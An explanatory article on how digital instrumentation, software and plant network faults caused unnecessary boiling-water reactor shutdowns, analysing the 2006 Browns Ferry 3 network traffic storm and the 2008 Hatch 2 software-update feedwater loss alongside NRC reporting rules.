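# Spurious reactor shutdowns caused by digital instrumentation and plant network faults

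## How a control or network fault can shut down a healthy reactor

A nuclear reactor shutdown is spurious if it would not have been needed without the failure of an instrument, a controller or a data network. Plants with older analogue instruments had such shutdowns too, but digital controls and shared networks added new causes. In August 2006 heavy network traffic stopped two large pumps at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama, and in March 2008 a software update cut off the water supply to the reactor at Hatch 2 in Georgia, although nothing had been wrong with either reactor.

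Some AI developers have published rules under which an automated test result can lead to a pause in training or deployment. The record of spurious reactor shutdowns has some bearing on whether a fault in the measuring equipment could cause such a pause.

### The boiling-water reactor

Browns Ferry 3 and Hatch 2 are boiling-water reactors. Water flows upward through the hot fuel inside a steel vessel and boils, and the steam goes straight to the turbine. A condenser turns the spent steam back into water, and pumps return this water, called feedwater, to the vessel. At full power the reactor boils water away so fast that the level drops within seconds of a loss of feedwater. If the level falls far enough to uncover the fuel, the fuel overheats. The fuel still needs water after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at several per cent of full power in the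 first moments and less as the hours pass.

Water returning from the condenser passes through condensate demineralizers, which are tanks of resin that remove dissolved impurities. They have no role in protecting the reactor, but the feedwater supply runs through them, so anything that closes their valves also deprives the pumps downstream of water.

The recirculation pumps drive water around inside the vessel and through the core. Their speed largely sets the reactor's power, so operators can adjust the plant's output by changing it. The chain reaction depends on slow neutrons, and liquid water slows neutrons far better than steam does. When the pumps speed up, the stronger flow sweeps steam bubbles out of the core, more neutrons slow down and the power rises. When the pumps slow, bubbles collect and the power falls.

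A sudden loss of both pumps lowers the power, but leaves it high for the small flow that remains. Bubbles and power can then drive each other up and down in growing swings. After the Browns Ferry shutdown, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the problem to plant owners in *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007). NRC staff wrote that plants generally may not deliberately run at high power and low flow. Some boiling-water reactors are allowed to run on one pump, but the staff warned that even there the abrupt loss of a pump could cause the same instability and lead to an automatic shutdown.

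### The protection system and the equipment around it

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a reactor by inserting all its control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. Operators can scram the reactor by hand, or the protection system can do it automatically. The system's safety-grade sensors and logic monitor quantities such as water level, pressure and neutron flux, and scram the reactor when any of these crosses its setpoint, a value designers chose in advance.

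The water-level setpoint for a scram at Hatch 2 left almost 13 feet of water over the fuel. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the reactor scrammed at 3 inches above the zero mark of the level instruments, and the top of the fuel is about 150 inches below that mark. A margin this large gives the emergency pumps time to start, but it also causes some scrams in situations that might have righted themselves.

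Instruments also drift from their settings. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022, 2013) describes a steam-line pressure switch that acted at 853 pounds per square inch, when its limit was 825 with an allowance of 15. The other switches doing the same job still worked, and the plant could keep running safely while technicians recalibrated the faulty one.

Reactor protection systems use redundant channels, which are separate sets of sensors and electronics that measure the same quantity. Each channel compares its reading with the setpoint, and the logic scrams the reactor only when enough channels agree. In a common arrangement, any two of four channels can trigger a scram, so a single faulty channel can neither shut down the plant with a false reading nor prevent a shutdown in a real emergency. How well this works depends on the voting rule and on whether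 the channels fail independently.

Most of the equipment in a plant lies outside the protection system. Pump drives, feedwater valves, demineralizer controls and turbine controls are non-safety control systems, which run the plant from day to day. Regulators hold them to lighter standards because the safety analysis does not rely on them in an accident. This is sensible, since an error in a feedwater controller should at worst upset the plant, and the protection system exists to deal with upsets. But an upset can make a scram necessary, so a fault in equipment held to lighter standards can still shut down the reactor.

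### Three routes to a spurious shutdown

The simplest route starts with a false reading that reaches the trip logic. In a false trip of this kind, the water level is normal, but the instruments show a wrong level and the control rods are inserted. Voting makes it hard for one faulty sensor to cause a false trip, so it usually takes either a second bad channel or a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables or gives false information to several supposedly independent devices at once.

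False signals from water-level instruments can shut down a healthy reactor. These instruments compare the pressure of the water in the vessel with the pressure of a reference column in a thin pipe outside it, and one pipe may serve several transmitters. When technicians refill the pipe, they can disturb the column and shift the transmitters' output just as a real change in level would. One plant reported to the NRC that backfilling its reactor level instruments had set off safety equipment when no condition in the reactor required it. The unit was already in cold shutdown, so it lost no output. If the reactor had been at power, a similar false signal in enough channels would have shut it down.

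In other cases every reading is correct. A controller wrongly closes a valve or stops a pump, the plant actually departs from normal, and the protection system responds as designed. At Hatch 2, the feedwater stopped and the water level fell, so by the time the protection system acted, the reactor needed the scram. More accurate sensors, more channels or a stricter vote would not have prevented it. The remedy has to address whatever allowed the controller to do the wrong thing.

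Finally, operators may have to shut the plant down because written procedures require an immediate manual scram after some equipment failures. The NUREG-1022 manual describes a boiling-water reactor where a circuit-breaker problem stopped both recirculation pumps without causing an automatic trip. The plant's procedure required a scram because power swings were possible, and the operators carried it out without complications. Browns Ferry 3 shut down in the same way, except that network traffic stopped the pumps.

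A control fault can also force a slower shutdown through the conditions of the operating licence. Each plant's licence includes Technical Specifications, which list the equipment that must be in working order and how long the reactor may run without it. In another case from the NRC manual, plant staff found a bad flow controller on the high-pressure coolant injection system, the steam-driven pump that refills the vessel in an emergency. Under the licence, they had seven days to fix it, provided that several other emergency systems stayed available. They replaced an amplifier and kept the reactor running. If the repair had taken more than seven days, they would have had to shut down a healthy reactor because of a fault in a standby system. Operators normally do this by reducing power gradually, so the shutdown need not involve an unplanned scram.

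The line between a real disturbance and a shutdown by rule is not very sharp. At Browns Ferry 3, the pumps had stopped and there was a real risk of instability, but unlike at Hatch 2, the operators ordered the scram, following their procedure. The distinction is still useful for prevention, because a plant owner can sometimes revise a procedure or a licence condition but cannot change how a reactor behaves without feedwater.

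### Valid and invalid actuations

American operators report these events under two federal rules. 10 CFR 50.72 requires a telephone call to the NRC within hours, and 10 CFR 50.73, *Licensee event report system*, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. Both rules distinguish between valid and invalid actuations, where an actuation is the operation of a safety system such as the scram logic, an emergency pump or a standby generator. The distinction is tricky enough that the NRC's training material lists it as a learning objective.

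An actuation is valid if it results from a valid signal or from a deliberate manual command that was not part of a planned test. A signal is valid if it arises from actual plant conditions that meet the requirements for starting the system. All other actuations are invalid.

The test considers only whether the plant's state called for the safety system, not why the plant was in that state. Two maintenance examples in the NRC manual show the difference. In one, a technician accidentally caused a short circuit during a calibration, which cut power to an essential electrical bus and started an emergency diesel generator. NRC staff classify that start as valid because the bus had actually lost power. In the other, workers at a boiling-water reactor had fitted a temporary wire to prevent unwanted actuations. When the wire lost contact, isolation valves closed and an emergency ventilation system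 started. Those actuations were invalid because the loose wire had changed only a signal, not the plant itself.

A valid actuation can have no effect. At a reactor in hot shutdown with all its rods already inserted, the water level dropped and the protection system produced a scram signal. The manual still treats the signal as valid because a sensor had measured a real physical quantity at its setpoint.

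Of the three routes, only the false trip is invalid under these definitions. A scram after a real disturbance is valid, and so is a manual scram under an emergency procedure. The operators of Hatch 2 telephoned the NRC within three hours of the scram and reported a valid actuation of safety systems, while the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation. They could classify it without knowing the cause because the water level had actually been low. "Valid" in this sense describes the signal and does not imply that the shutdown was necessary.

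Spurious shutdowns are hard to count because a search for invalid actuations would miss both Hatch 2 and Browns Ferry 3. Under the telephone rule, the operator must report any scram within four hours if the scram logic operates while the chain reaction is running, whether or not the actuation was valid, unless it was part of a planned sequence. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 30, 2024* (2024), for example, describes a reactor at 94 per cent power that tripped after an electrical fault in its turbine. The operator reported the trip under that general heading and described only the start of the auxiliary feedwater pumps as "valid". Learning whether a shutdown was spurious requires reading the written report, which must include the cause of each failure, if known, its mechanism and the responses of the safety systems.

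Manual scrams have also caused confusion about what must be reported. After the breaker failure that stopped both recirculation pumps, the plant's owner first withdrew its telephone report because it believed the event was not reportable. NRC staff disagreed. A failure had forced the operators into the procedure, and a scram made for that reason does not count as planned just because the procedure was written in advance.

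These reports mostly omit false readings that don't cause a scram. A system counts as having actuated once enough channels have tripped to complete its minimum logic, and NRC staff have tentatively agreed that this holds even if nothing else in the system changes state. A single false channel trip below that threshold is normally not reportable. But if conditions required the whole system to act and only one channel did, the operator must report the missed trip, meaning the failure of a trigger to act when the measured quantity has crossed its limit.

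### Why an unnecessary shutdown matters for safety

A plant that shuts down unnecessarily loses electricity sales, often for days, but the reporting rules are concerned with safety. According to the NRC manual, they are based on the premise that safety systems should work properly when called upon and that plants should not challenge them frequently or unnecessarily.

Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency pump fails to start on one demand in a hundred. A plant that needs it once every ten years can expect one failure in a thousand years of operation. If spurious shutdowns raise the demand to once a year, the expected interval between failures drops to a hundred years, even though the pump is just as reliable. Most of those failures would be harmless, because other systems can do the same work. But each unnecessary demand temporarily uses up one layer of defence, leaving the plant more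 exposed to a second fault.

Such demands are common even when a shutdown goes smoothly. The reactor in the 2024 report needed auxiliary feedwater to carry away decay heat after a trip that its operators described as not complex. At Hatch 2, flow from the high-pressure injection system began to oscillate, and operators had to take manual control of it. The NRC wrote that the Browns Ferry 3 event "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems", although only non-safety equipment failed.

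A spurious shutdown can reveal defects because it places a real demand on safety systems. The oscillating flow at Hatch 2 might otherwise have gone unnoticed until a more serious event. When an invalid actuation exposes a defect that would have stopped a safety system from doing its job, the owner has to report the defect under other parts of the rules. But operators can choose when to test a pump, with the rest of the plant steady and the backup systems ready, whereas they cannot choose the timing or conditions of a spurious shutdown.

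An unnecessary scram is still less serious than a missed one. A reactor that shuts down on a false reading will normally cool down safely, but one that keeps running while its water level falls may destroy its fuel. Designers therefore accept some false trips to keep missed ones very rare. That tradeoff applies to the setpoints and voting inside the protection system, and it does not justify tolerating a pump controller that stops working when the network is busy.

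## Browns Ferry 3, 2006: network traffic stops both recirculation pumps

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, runs the Browns Ferry plant near Athens, Alabama. In August 2006 two of its three boiling-water reactors, units 2 and 3, were running at full power. Unit 1 was shut down, with no fuel in its core.

Unit 3 had two recirculation pumps, 3A and 3B. An electric motor turned each pump, and a variable frequency drive set the motor's speed by supplying current at a frequency that operators could adjust. The drives therefore set the flow through the core. Microprocessor-based controllers ran the drives, and TVA had connected these controllers to the plant's integrated computer system network, which used Ethernet. The network also connected a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that ran the condensate demineralizers (water-cleaning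 tanks).

### The morning of 19 August

Both pumps stopped at 11:05 on a Saturday morning. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2006* (2006), the operators followed 3-AOI-68-1, a plant procedure for abnormal conditions, and scrammed the reactor by hand. All the control rods went in fully.

The water level then dropped to Level 3, where the plant automatically isolates several systems. This drop is normal after a scram from power, because steam bubbles in the core collapse and the water takes up less room. The isolation logic shut off the reactor's water cleanup system and the normal ventilation, and started emergency ventilation for the control room and three trains of filtered exhaust. The ordinary feedwater system brought the level back to normal, steam bypassed the turbine and went to the condenser, and no relief valve opened.

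The operators telephoned the NRC about three hours after the scram, before they knew why the pumps had stopped. They listed the isolation as a valid actuation because the water had reached Level 3. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 6, 2006* (2006) also describes a false reading that evening, when the reactor was already shut down. A sudden change in steam flow disturbed the level instruments, and the main steam valves closed on a low-water signal although the level was normal.

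NRC staff described the investigation in Information Notice 2007-15, which they sent to plant owners eight months after the event. The drive controllers had stopped responding. Operators switched the control power off and on, reset the controllers and restarted the drives. TVA also found that the demineralizer PLC had failed at the same time. This was a useful clue because the PLC shared a network with the drive controllers but had no part in pumping water through the core.

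NRC staff did not explain how an unresponsive controller caused a pump to stop. Engineers often design a drive to shut off when it loses commands from its controller, so this is probably what happened.

### Power before the pumps stopped

Official documents give different figures for the reactor's power. The telephone report lists unit 3 at 100 per cent before the event, but an NRC letter to Congress in July 2007 describes a manual shutdown from 40 per cent (NRC, 2007).

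Both figures can be right, because the power falls as soon as the pumps stop. Some water still flows through the core, since the hot mixture of water and steam rises and cooler water sinks to replace it. In a typical boiling-water reactor, this natural circulation supplies about a third of the full flow, and the power settles at roughly half its former level or somewhat less. A reactor that lost both pumps at full power could therefore have been near 40 per cent when the operators scrammed it.

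Another TVA report supports this reading. Ten days later, with unit 3 back at full power, the turbine's control system began to leak hydraulic fluid and the operators had to scram the reactor again. O'Grady (2006) wrote in *Licensee Event Report (LER) 50-296/2006-003-00* that the operators had cut power to about 78 per cent two minutes before the scram. The power-level box on the form gives 100 per cent, the level before the leak began.

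Unit 3 was most likely at full power until 11:05 and fell to about 40 per cent in the short interval before the scram. The 2006 telephone report gives a single time for the loss of both pumps and mentions no earlier power reduction. A reactor can also reach about 40 per cent by losing the pumps one at a time. In an event at Browns Ferry 2, described in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 30, 2025* (2025), operators reduced power from 100 to 39 per cent after one pump tripped, then shut the reactor down by hand when they lost the other.

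Forty per cent power is unremarkable when the pumps are running but high for the flow with only natural circulation, so the lower figure does not make the event milder.

### Why high power with low flow can be unstable

Extra steam weakens the chain reaction, which normally helps to limit the power, but only after a delay. Heat takes several seconds to pass from the inside of a fuel rod into the water, and bubbles that form low in the core have to travel to the top before they leave it. With the pumps off, the water moves more slowly, so the delay is longer.

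If a little extra steam forms near the bottom of the core, the power drops as the steam rises. Boiling then slows, but by then the extra steam has left the core. The core now holds too little steam, so the power climbs past its starting point and produces another surge of steam.

The flow can amplify this cycle. Steam takes up far more room than water and is harder to push through the narrow channels around the fuel rods, so a surge of steam in the upper part of a channel slows the water entering below. The slower water then boils more. High power and low flow both increase the proportion of steam in the core, which strengthens the cycle.

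Engineers measure stability by the decay ratio, the height of one peak in an oscillation divided by the height of the peak before it. The oscillation dies out if the ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For example, a swing of 2 per cent of full power shrinks to about 0.1 per cent after four cycles if the decay ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is 1.3, the same swing grows to about 28 per cent after ten cycles, which takes less than a minute because each cycle typically lasts a few seconds.

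Large power swings can damage fuel even when the average power is modest. At the top of a swing, a fuel rod may produce heat faster than the water can carry it away, and its metal casing can overheat. In some oscillations, power rises on one side of the core while it falls on the other, so an instrument that averages over the whole core shows little change. These are good reasons for a procedure to require an immediate scram rather than wait to see whether an oscillation develops. NRC staff reported no oscillation at Browns Ferry 3.

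Operators avoid such conditions by using a power/flow map, a chart of the permitted combinations of reactor power and core flow. The NRC's quarterly inspection report *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2007) describes a case at the opposite edge of the map, where the flow is too high. In February 2007 unit 2 was at 91 per cent power, for which the map allowed at most 106.1 per cent of rated flow. Inspectors saw the flow vary between 105.7 and 106.8 per cent. They recorded a non-cited violation because its safety significance was very low and TVA had already entered the problem in its corrective action programme. Losing both pumps at once changes the flow far more than this.

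### How broadcast traffic locks up a controller

Devices on an Ethernet network exchange data in frames, each of which starts with a destination address. A device's network chip normally discards frames addressed to other devices, so the main processor never handles them. A broadcast frame is addressed to every device on the network, so each chip passes it to its processor, which must take time to read it, even if only to discard it. Broadcasts have ordinary uses, such as finding out which device holds a particular address. A large number of them, called a broadcast storm, can slow a device's response to commands or lock it up.

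A worked example shows how little traffic this may take. The smallest Ethernet frame has 64 bytes, or 512 bits. The sender adds 64 bits that let receivers synchronise, and then leaves a gap as long as 96 bits before the next frame. Each frame thus occupies the cable for the time of 672 bits. A network that carries 10 million bits per second, like the one at Browns Ferry, can carry at most

10,000,000 / 672 ≈ 14,880 frames per second.

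If a controller needs 100 microseconds to read and discard one broadcast frame, it can handle 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000 frames per second when it does nothing else. The 100 microseconds is an assumed figure, not a measurement of the Browns Ferry drives.

| Broadcast frames per second | Share of network capacity | Processor time needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 10% |
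| 6,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 100% |
| 14,880 | 100% | 149% |

The controller must also run the pump. If its control program needs 40 per cent of the processor's time, the processor reaches its limit at 6,000 frames per second, when more than half of the network's capacity is still free. In many controllers an arriving frame interrupts whatever program is running, so reading frames takes precedence over controlling the pump. At the maximum rate, 4,880 more frames arrive each second than the processor can clear. A 64-frame memory buffer fills in about 13 milliseconds, and the controller then starts to lose frames, including any that contain real commands.

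The number of frames matters much more here than the number of bits. The largest standard frame takes up 12,304 bits of the network's capacity, so the same network can carry only about 813 per second. If each still takes 100 microseconds to read, even a full network uses only 8 per cent of the processor's time. An engineer who watched only the percentage of capacity in use could be alarmed by this harmless traffic and miss a dangerous stream of small frames.

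A faster network can make an old controller more vulnerable. At 100 million bits per second, the controller in the example would saturate when traffic was below 7 per cent of the network's capacity. According to NRC staff, common contributors to such network failures include incompatible devices, expansion without an overall plan, and failure to maintain suitable conditions for older equipment on the network.

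Overload does not fully explain the behaviour of the drives. A controller that is only overloaded should recover when the traffic stops, but the operators at Browns Ferry had to switch the power off and on. Either the storm was still under way when they found the controllers unresponsive, or the software had entered a state it could not recover from on its own. Some control-system specialists suspected the software. Peterson, who writes on control-system security, treated the event as a case study in the reliability of the protocol stack, the code that handles network messages. Eric Byres, who heads a security firm, told IT World Canada that he suspected faulty networking code in the controllers.

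The plant's redundancy gave little protection against the storm, a common-cause failure that originated in the network. The reactor had two recirculation pumps, and the demineralizers had a dual redundant PLC system, so that one part could take over if the other failed. But a spare processor is little help when the same broadcast frames reach both processors.

### What the tests established

TVA's staff tested the drive controllers at the plant and confirmed that heavy network traffic could make them fail. They also found that the existing 10-megabit network could carry enough traffic to cause this failure. NRC staff found that these results agreed with industry literature and test reports on other network devices.

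TVA concluded that the root cause was excessive network traffic that made the drive controllers malfunction. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. Tests showed that such traffic could have stopped the drives, and the simultaneous failure of the PLC makes a shared network problem much more likely than separate breakdowns. NRC staff cited no recording of the traffic at 11:05, which would have been direct evidence.

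Such a recording would also have helped TVA determine where the traffic came from, which it never did. The demineralizer PLC may have failed and flooded the network, disabling the drive controllers, or another source may have flooded the network and disabled both the PLC and the drive controllers.

According to NRC staff, TVA investigated the PLC because devices with memory faults had been known in other industries to transmit data continuously and lock up neighbouring devices. But the PLC's vendor supplied information indicating that the PLC's failure was probably caused by the network traffic. The vendor has an interest in that conclusion, though it also knows the product better than most. Either explanation would account for the simultaneous failures, so they do not show which is correct.

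TVA had also connected unit 2's pump drives to the plant network, yet unit 2 stayed at full power. Perhaps the storm began close to unit 3's equipment and did not spread to the rest of the network. That would fit a faulty PLC on unit 3, but also any other faulty device there. NRC staff did not describe how the network was divided.

Some later accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. The Register (2007) reported that a malfunctioning PLC had apparently caused the deluge of data, but later in its coverage it dropped the qualification and said the flood from the controller made the drives hang. It cited the NRC notice as its source, but NRC staff left the question open in that notice, and the only evidence they reported on it went against this explanation.

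IT World Canada described the origin of the traffic as unclear, which is closer to the official account. Peterson quoted the NRC's passage on the unresolved cause, and OODA Loop, a trade publication, quoted the finding that the PLC and the drive controllers had failed together. Tofino Security's *Case Profile* named traffic between two vendors' control products as the likely cause, but NRC staff made no such finding. Tofino sells equipment for dividing up control networks, and its profile explains why that equipment would have helped. The company also estimated that the plant lost $600,000 in revenue over two days offline.

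Replacing or repairing the PLC would remove the source of the storm only if the PLC caused the storm rather than being disrupted by it. Either way, the pump drives had a weakness that needed correcting, because a fault elsewhere on the network should not have been able to stop them.

### Congress asks about an outside source

In May 2007, Bennie Thompson, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, and James Langevin, chairman of its cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the NRC about the event. They were concerned that the traffic might have come from outside the plant. They first asked whether the NRC had conclusively determined the source of the data storm.

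The NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, answered no to that question on 20 July, but the agency was confident that the failure had not been a cyber attack. It argued mainly that the control network was physically and electrically independent of any network reaching outside the plant. The drive controllers could not be accessed remotely. TVA and NRC staff had also considered how the failed components were configured and how they had failed, and had seen no evidence of outside influence.

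A TVA spokesman had made a similar point to The Register in May. He said that the network was not connected to the one outside the plant, but that it linked a very large number of controllers and devices inside and could end up with more information than it could handle.

The NRC could rule out an outside connection without finding the source of the traffic, so its two answers are compatible. The network's isolation is good evidence against an attack over the internet, but weaker evidence against malicious software brought in on a laptop or a deliberate act by someone on the site, since neither needs an outside connection. For those possibilities, the NRC had to rely on the equipment's failure modes and the absence of suspicious evidence. An accidental fault remains the most natural explanation, given the demonstrated weakness of the drives and the known history of such storms, but the public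 record does not rule out every alternative.

According to the committee's letter, the NRC had concluded that Browns Ferry's drive controllers once had a remote access capability, which was removed before the incident. The committee thought there was a strong possibility that outsiders could still reach controllers at other plants, and asked whether the NRC had reviewed them. The NRC answered yes, but the review it described was incomplete. The agency had assessed cybersecurity at four plants in 2004, and all plants had finished assessing themselves in May 2007. NRC staff had yet to review those self-assessments to find out whether, and how, plants were using remotely accessible controllers.

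Thompson and Langevin also asked whether the NRC would investigate the event under its maintenance rule, which requires owners to monitor how well their maintenance works. The NRC replied that it had already reviewed the event in detail, and that its inspectors at the plant had confirmed during that review that the safety systems worked as designed. It would assess TVA's repairs through routine inspections. Their letter also included questions about networks that link safety and non-safety equipment, which later rules on separation address.

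### The repairs and the missing source

Before restarting unit 3, TVA disconnected its drive controllers from the plant network. It did the same at unit 2, where the pumps had kept running. The pumps could evidently run without the connection.

TVA then developed a network firewall that limits both the connections to a controller and the amount of traffic that reaches it, and installed one on each unit's drive controller and demineralizer controller. In the worked example, a firewall that admitted at most 500 frames per second would limit traffic handling to 5 per cent of the processor's time, however heavy the traffic became elsewhere. This protection works even when the source of the traffic is unknown. The NRC judged the repairs appropriate. In Information Notice 2007-15, it asked other owners to consider similar steps but did not require them to act or respond.

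Limiting network traffic prevents only one kind of fault. On 9 February 2007, less than six months after the storm, TVA was modifying the control-logic software of unit 3's demineralizers with the plant online when the demineralizers closed off the flow of condensate. This reduced the feedwater supply, and NRC records show that the reactor scrammed automatically from 100 per cent power on falling water level. A firewall against excessive traffic could not have prevented this, because the disturbance came from the plant's own software work. It would not have helped in May 2014 either, when an interruption in the power supply again stopped both of unit 3's recirculation pumps, according to the Times Free Press article *TVA Browns Ferry nuclear reactor shuts down after pumps fail*.

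During the recovery from the February scram, an operator mistakenly restarted pump 3B when the water in its loop and the water in the reactor vessel differed in temperature by 72 degrees Fahrenheit. The licence allowed a difference of 50 degrees, to limit the stress on the metal. NRC inspectors found that the stress had not been large enough to damage the reactor's pressure boundary. Like the false low-water signal on the evening of 19 August, this error would not have occurred if the reactor had stayed at power.

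Eleven months after the storm, the NRC could not say conclusively what had caused it. If the source was a device other than the PLC, TVA may have restarted the reactor with that device still on the network. The firewalls would keep its traffic away from the pump drives and the demineralizers, but another storm could still reach any controller without a firewall. NRC staff described tests only on the drive controllers, so they gave plant owners no figure for how much traffic other devices could withstand.

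## Hatch 2, 2008: a software update cuts off the feedwater

The Edwin I. Hatch plant near Baxley, Georgia, has two boiling-water reactors. On Friday 7 March 2008, unit 2 was running at full power when it lost its feedwater, and it scrammed automatically at 14:46. The trouble began with a software update on an office computer. It was caused by the content of the network messages, whereas at Browns Ferry the amount of traffic had probably stopped the pumps.

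### The update and the reboot

Three months later, Krebs (2008) described the update in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*. An engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had installed it on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize the data between the computer and that control system. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system.

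Synchronization keeps two copies of the same data identical. A monitoring computer normally needs only one-way copying, from the control system to the office. The office copy can then be wrong or missing without affecting the plant. With two-way synchronization, a change on either machine overwrites the value on the other, so an office computer can alter data that the control system uses to run equipment.

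Software that copies data in both directions needs a rule for choosing between copies that disagree. One common rule keeps whichever value changed last. This rule can fail after a reboot, because a program that starts with empty memory may fill it with zeros and mark them as new. The table tracks a flow value of 500 units through an invented example.

| Time | Value on the control system | Value on the office computer | Event |
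|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 500, changed at 9:00 | 500, changed at 9:00 | The copies agree |
| 9:10 | 500, changed at 9:00 | none | The office computer reboots |
| 9:12 | 500, changed at 9:00 | 0, changed at 9:12 | The office program starts with a blank value |
| 9:13 | 0, changed at 9:12 | 0, changed at 9:12 | The newer value overwrites the older one |

The software in this example follows its rule correctly, but the rule treats a new blank value the same as a new measurement. Krebs did not describe the rule the Hatch software used. The company's spokeswoman said the reboot forced "a similar reset" in the control machine, which could mean that the machine lost its data or that it restarted.

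A failed connection would probably have done less harm, because a controller that loses contact with an office computer can usually keep running on its own measurements and settings. At Hatch the connection worked, and the control system accepted the data it carried. The traffic limits that TVA installed after the Browns Ferry storm would have been little use here, since a synchronization message may need only a few frames.

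It is unclear why earlier reboots had not caused the same trouble. Krebs attributed the synchronization to the update in one passage and to the software in general in another. If the update introduced it, this may have been the first reboot that could reset the control system. If the synchronization was older, previous reboots may have happened during refuelling outages, when the reactor was already shut down. Or installing the update may have erased data that an ordinary reboot would have preserved. In all these cases, the update could have passed a trial on an isolated office computer, which is a problem for rules on testing software changes.

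### What the staff knew about the link

Carrie Phillips, the Southern Company spokeswoman, told Krebs that technicians had known before the shutdown about full two-way communication between certain computers on the corporate and control networks. They had discovered it while investigating cyber vulnerabilities but had not yet corrected it.

According to Phillips, the engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronized data between the two networks, or that rebooting the office computer would force a reset on the other network. Anyone who knew both facts could have disconnected the computer first or waited until the reactor was shut down for refuelling.

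The link led to a shutdown without any attack, when an authorised engineer rebooted a computer. People who look for cyber vulnerabilities tend to think of a link like this as a way in for an intruder, so removing it can seem less urgent because the danger appears to depend on an attack. Phillips did not say how long the technicians had known about the link, so it is hard to judge whether the company was slow to act or just unlucky.

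Other utilities had similar links. Krebs also reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised TVA a month earlier for a connection between its corporate network, which had internet access, and systems that controlled power production. The criticism covered TVA's systems in general, so it does not by itself contradict the NRC's statement that the control network at Browns Ferry was isolated.

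### The fall in water level

The operators reported the water levels to the NRC by telephone that afternoon. The table gives them relative to instrument zero, which is about 150 inches above the top of the fuel.

| Level relative to instrument zero | Water above the fuel | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inches above | about 153 inches | The reactor scrammed |
| 35 inches below | about 115 inches | Two emergency injection systems started |
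| about 60 inches below | about 90 inches | The level reached its lowest point |

The water level fell about 63 inches after reaching the scram setpoint, a loss of some 41 per cent of the water above the fuel. Part of this drop is normal after a scram, but decay heat also continued to boil water away, and the feedwater system was no longer replacing it. The operators at Browns Ferry had been able to restore the level with ordinary feedwater after their scram, but Hatch needed its emergency pumps.

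One of these pumps belonged to the high-pressure coolant injection system and the other to the much smaller reactor core isolation cooling system. Steam turbines drive both. According to a plant's report to the NRC, the larger system draws water from a storage tank or from the suppression pool, a large body of water inside the containment. It can inject water at vessel pressures from about 160 pounds per square inch up to full operating pressure, and it starts automatically when the water level is low. The level at Hatch fell another 25 inches after the start signal because turbines need time to reach speed and the first water injected has to make up for what is still boiling away.

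The two systems restored the water level, and operators then maintained it with the small flow that serves the control rods' hydraulic drives. Steam went to the condenser through valves that bypass the turbine, no relief valve opened, and the plant kept its normal electricity supply from the grid. The water never fell below 90 inches above the fuel, so the fuel was not close to being uncovered, but the plant had used a large part of the margin that normally separates routine operation from fuel damage.

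### Did the safety systems misread missing data?

Citing a report filed with the NRC, Krebs wrote that the plant's safety systems had wrongly registered the lack of data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel. If he was right, the water level was normal when the reactor scrammed, and this was a false trip.

The operators' account to the NRC shows that the water level in the reactor vessel was low. They reported an actual loss of feedwater, after which the level fell past two setpoints more than three feet apart and kept falling before the emergency systems brought it back up. If the level had been normal all along, the water those systems injected would have raised it well above normal.

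The 2008 scram also came at the usual setpoint, 3 inches above instrument zero. The plant's report to the NRC on a November 1995 event, when water drained out of the unit 2 vessel during a refuelling shutdown, gives the same figure. The protection system therefore responded in 2008 to a true reading at its normal threshold. By contrast, the plant's owner told the NRC that unit 2 had a false trip on another occasion, when work on a pressure transmitter disturbed a shared sensing line and sent a false low-level signal.

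So before the level fell, the bad data must have affected a control system that could interrupt the feedwater. Krebs may have been close to the truth about the misreading and wrong only about which system made it. For example, a control system could have treated a blank value as a shortage of water in a tank or at the inlet of a pump. Controls commonly stop a pump when water is short, because running it without enough can damage it. Stopping the pump would then have caused a real shortage in the reactor. Alternatively, the reset may have changed a valve's commanded position without any false measurement. Either mechanism would have produced the water levels that the operators reported.

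Krebs most likely took the software explanation from the plant's written report, which was due by 6 May, 60 days after the event. He published his article on 5 June. He cannot have taken the explanation from the telephone notification, because the operators did not yet know the cause when they made it.

Two NRC records give slight further support to the company's account. Southern Nuclear's *Supplement to Licensee Event Report 2-2008-001* (2008) shows that the operator's first written report on unit 2 that year was about a leaking vent pipe. The NRC's *Human Factors Information System (HFIS)* (2009), a catalogue of human and organisational errors described in plant reports, has entries for the unit's third report of 2008. NRC staff attributed that event to a wrongly classified or prioritised problem, inadequate evaluation and a failure to take action. This fits what Phillips said about a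 link that staff had found but not corrected. But the catalogue does not identify the event, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The connection between the reboot and the loss of feedwater thus rests on the Washington Post article. The article is fairly good evidence because Phillips, speaking for the company, confirmed its main points, including an embarrassing one about the delayed correction. But Krebs did not name the control system that lost its data, or the pump or valve that interrupted the flow.

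The condensate demineralizers are the most likely location of the fault. Their controls handle water chemistry, which matches the chemical data on the office computer. Closing their valves also cuts the supply to the feedwater pumps, as happened at Browns Ferry 3 in February 2007. The heading of the Hatch notification refers to a loss of "condensate feedwater", which would fit a fault in the demineralizers or in the pump controls.

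### How one fault can stop every feedwater pump

One control system could cut off all of the reactor's feedwater at Hatch 2 because the water passes through several sets of pumps in series. Condensate pumps draw it from the condenser, booster pumps raise its pressure, and reactor feed pumps force it into the vessel. Each set depends on the one before it for water at its inlet. If the supply fails at an early stage, the later pumps trip automatically to prevent damage, even though nothing is wrong with them.

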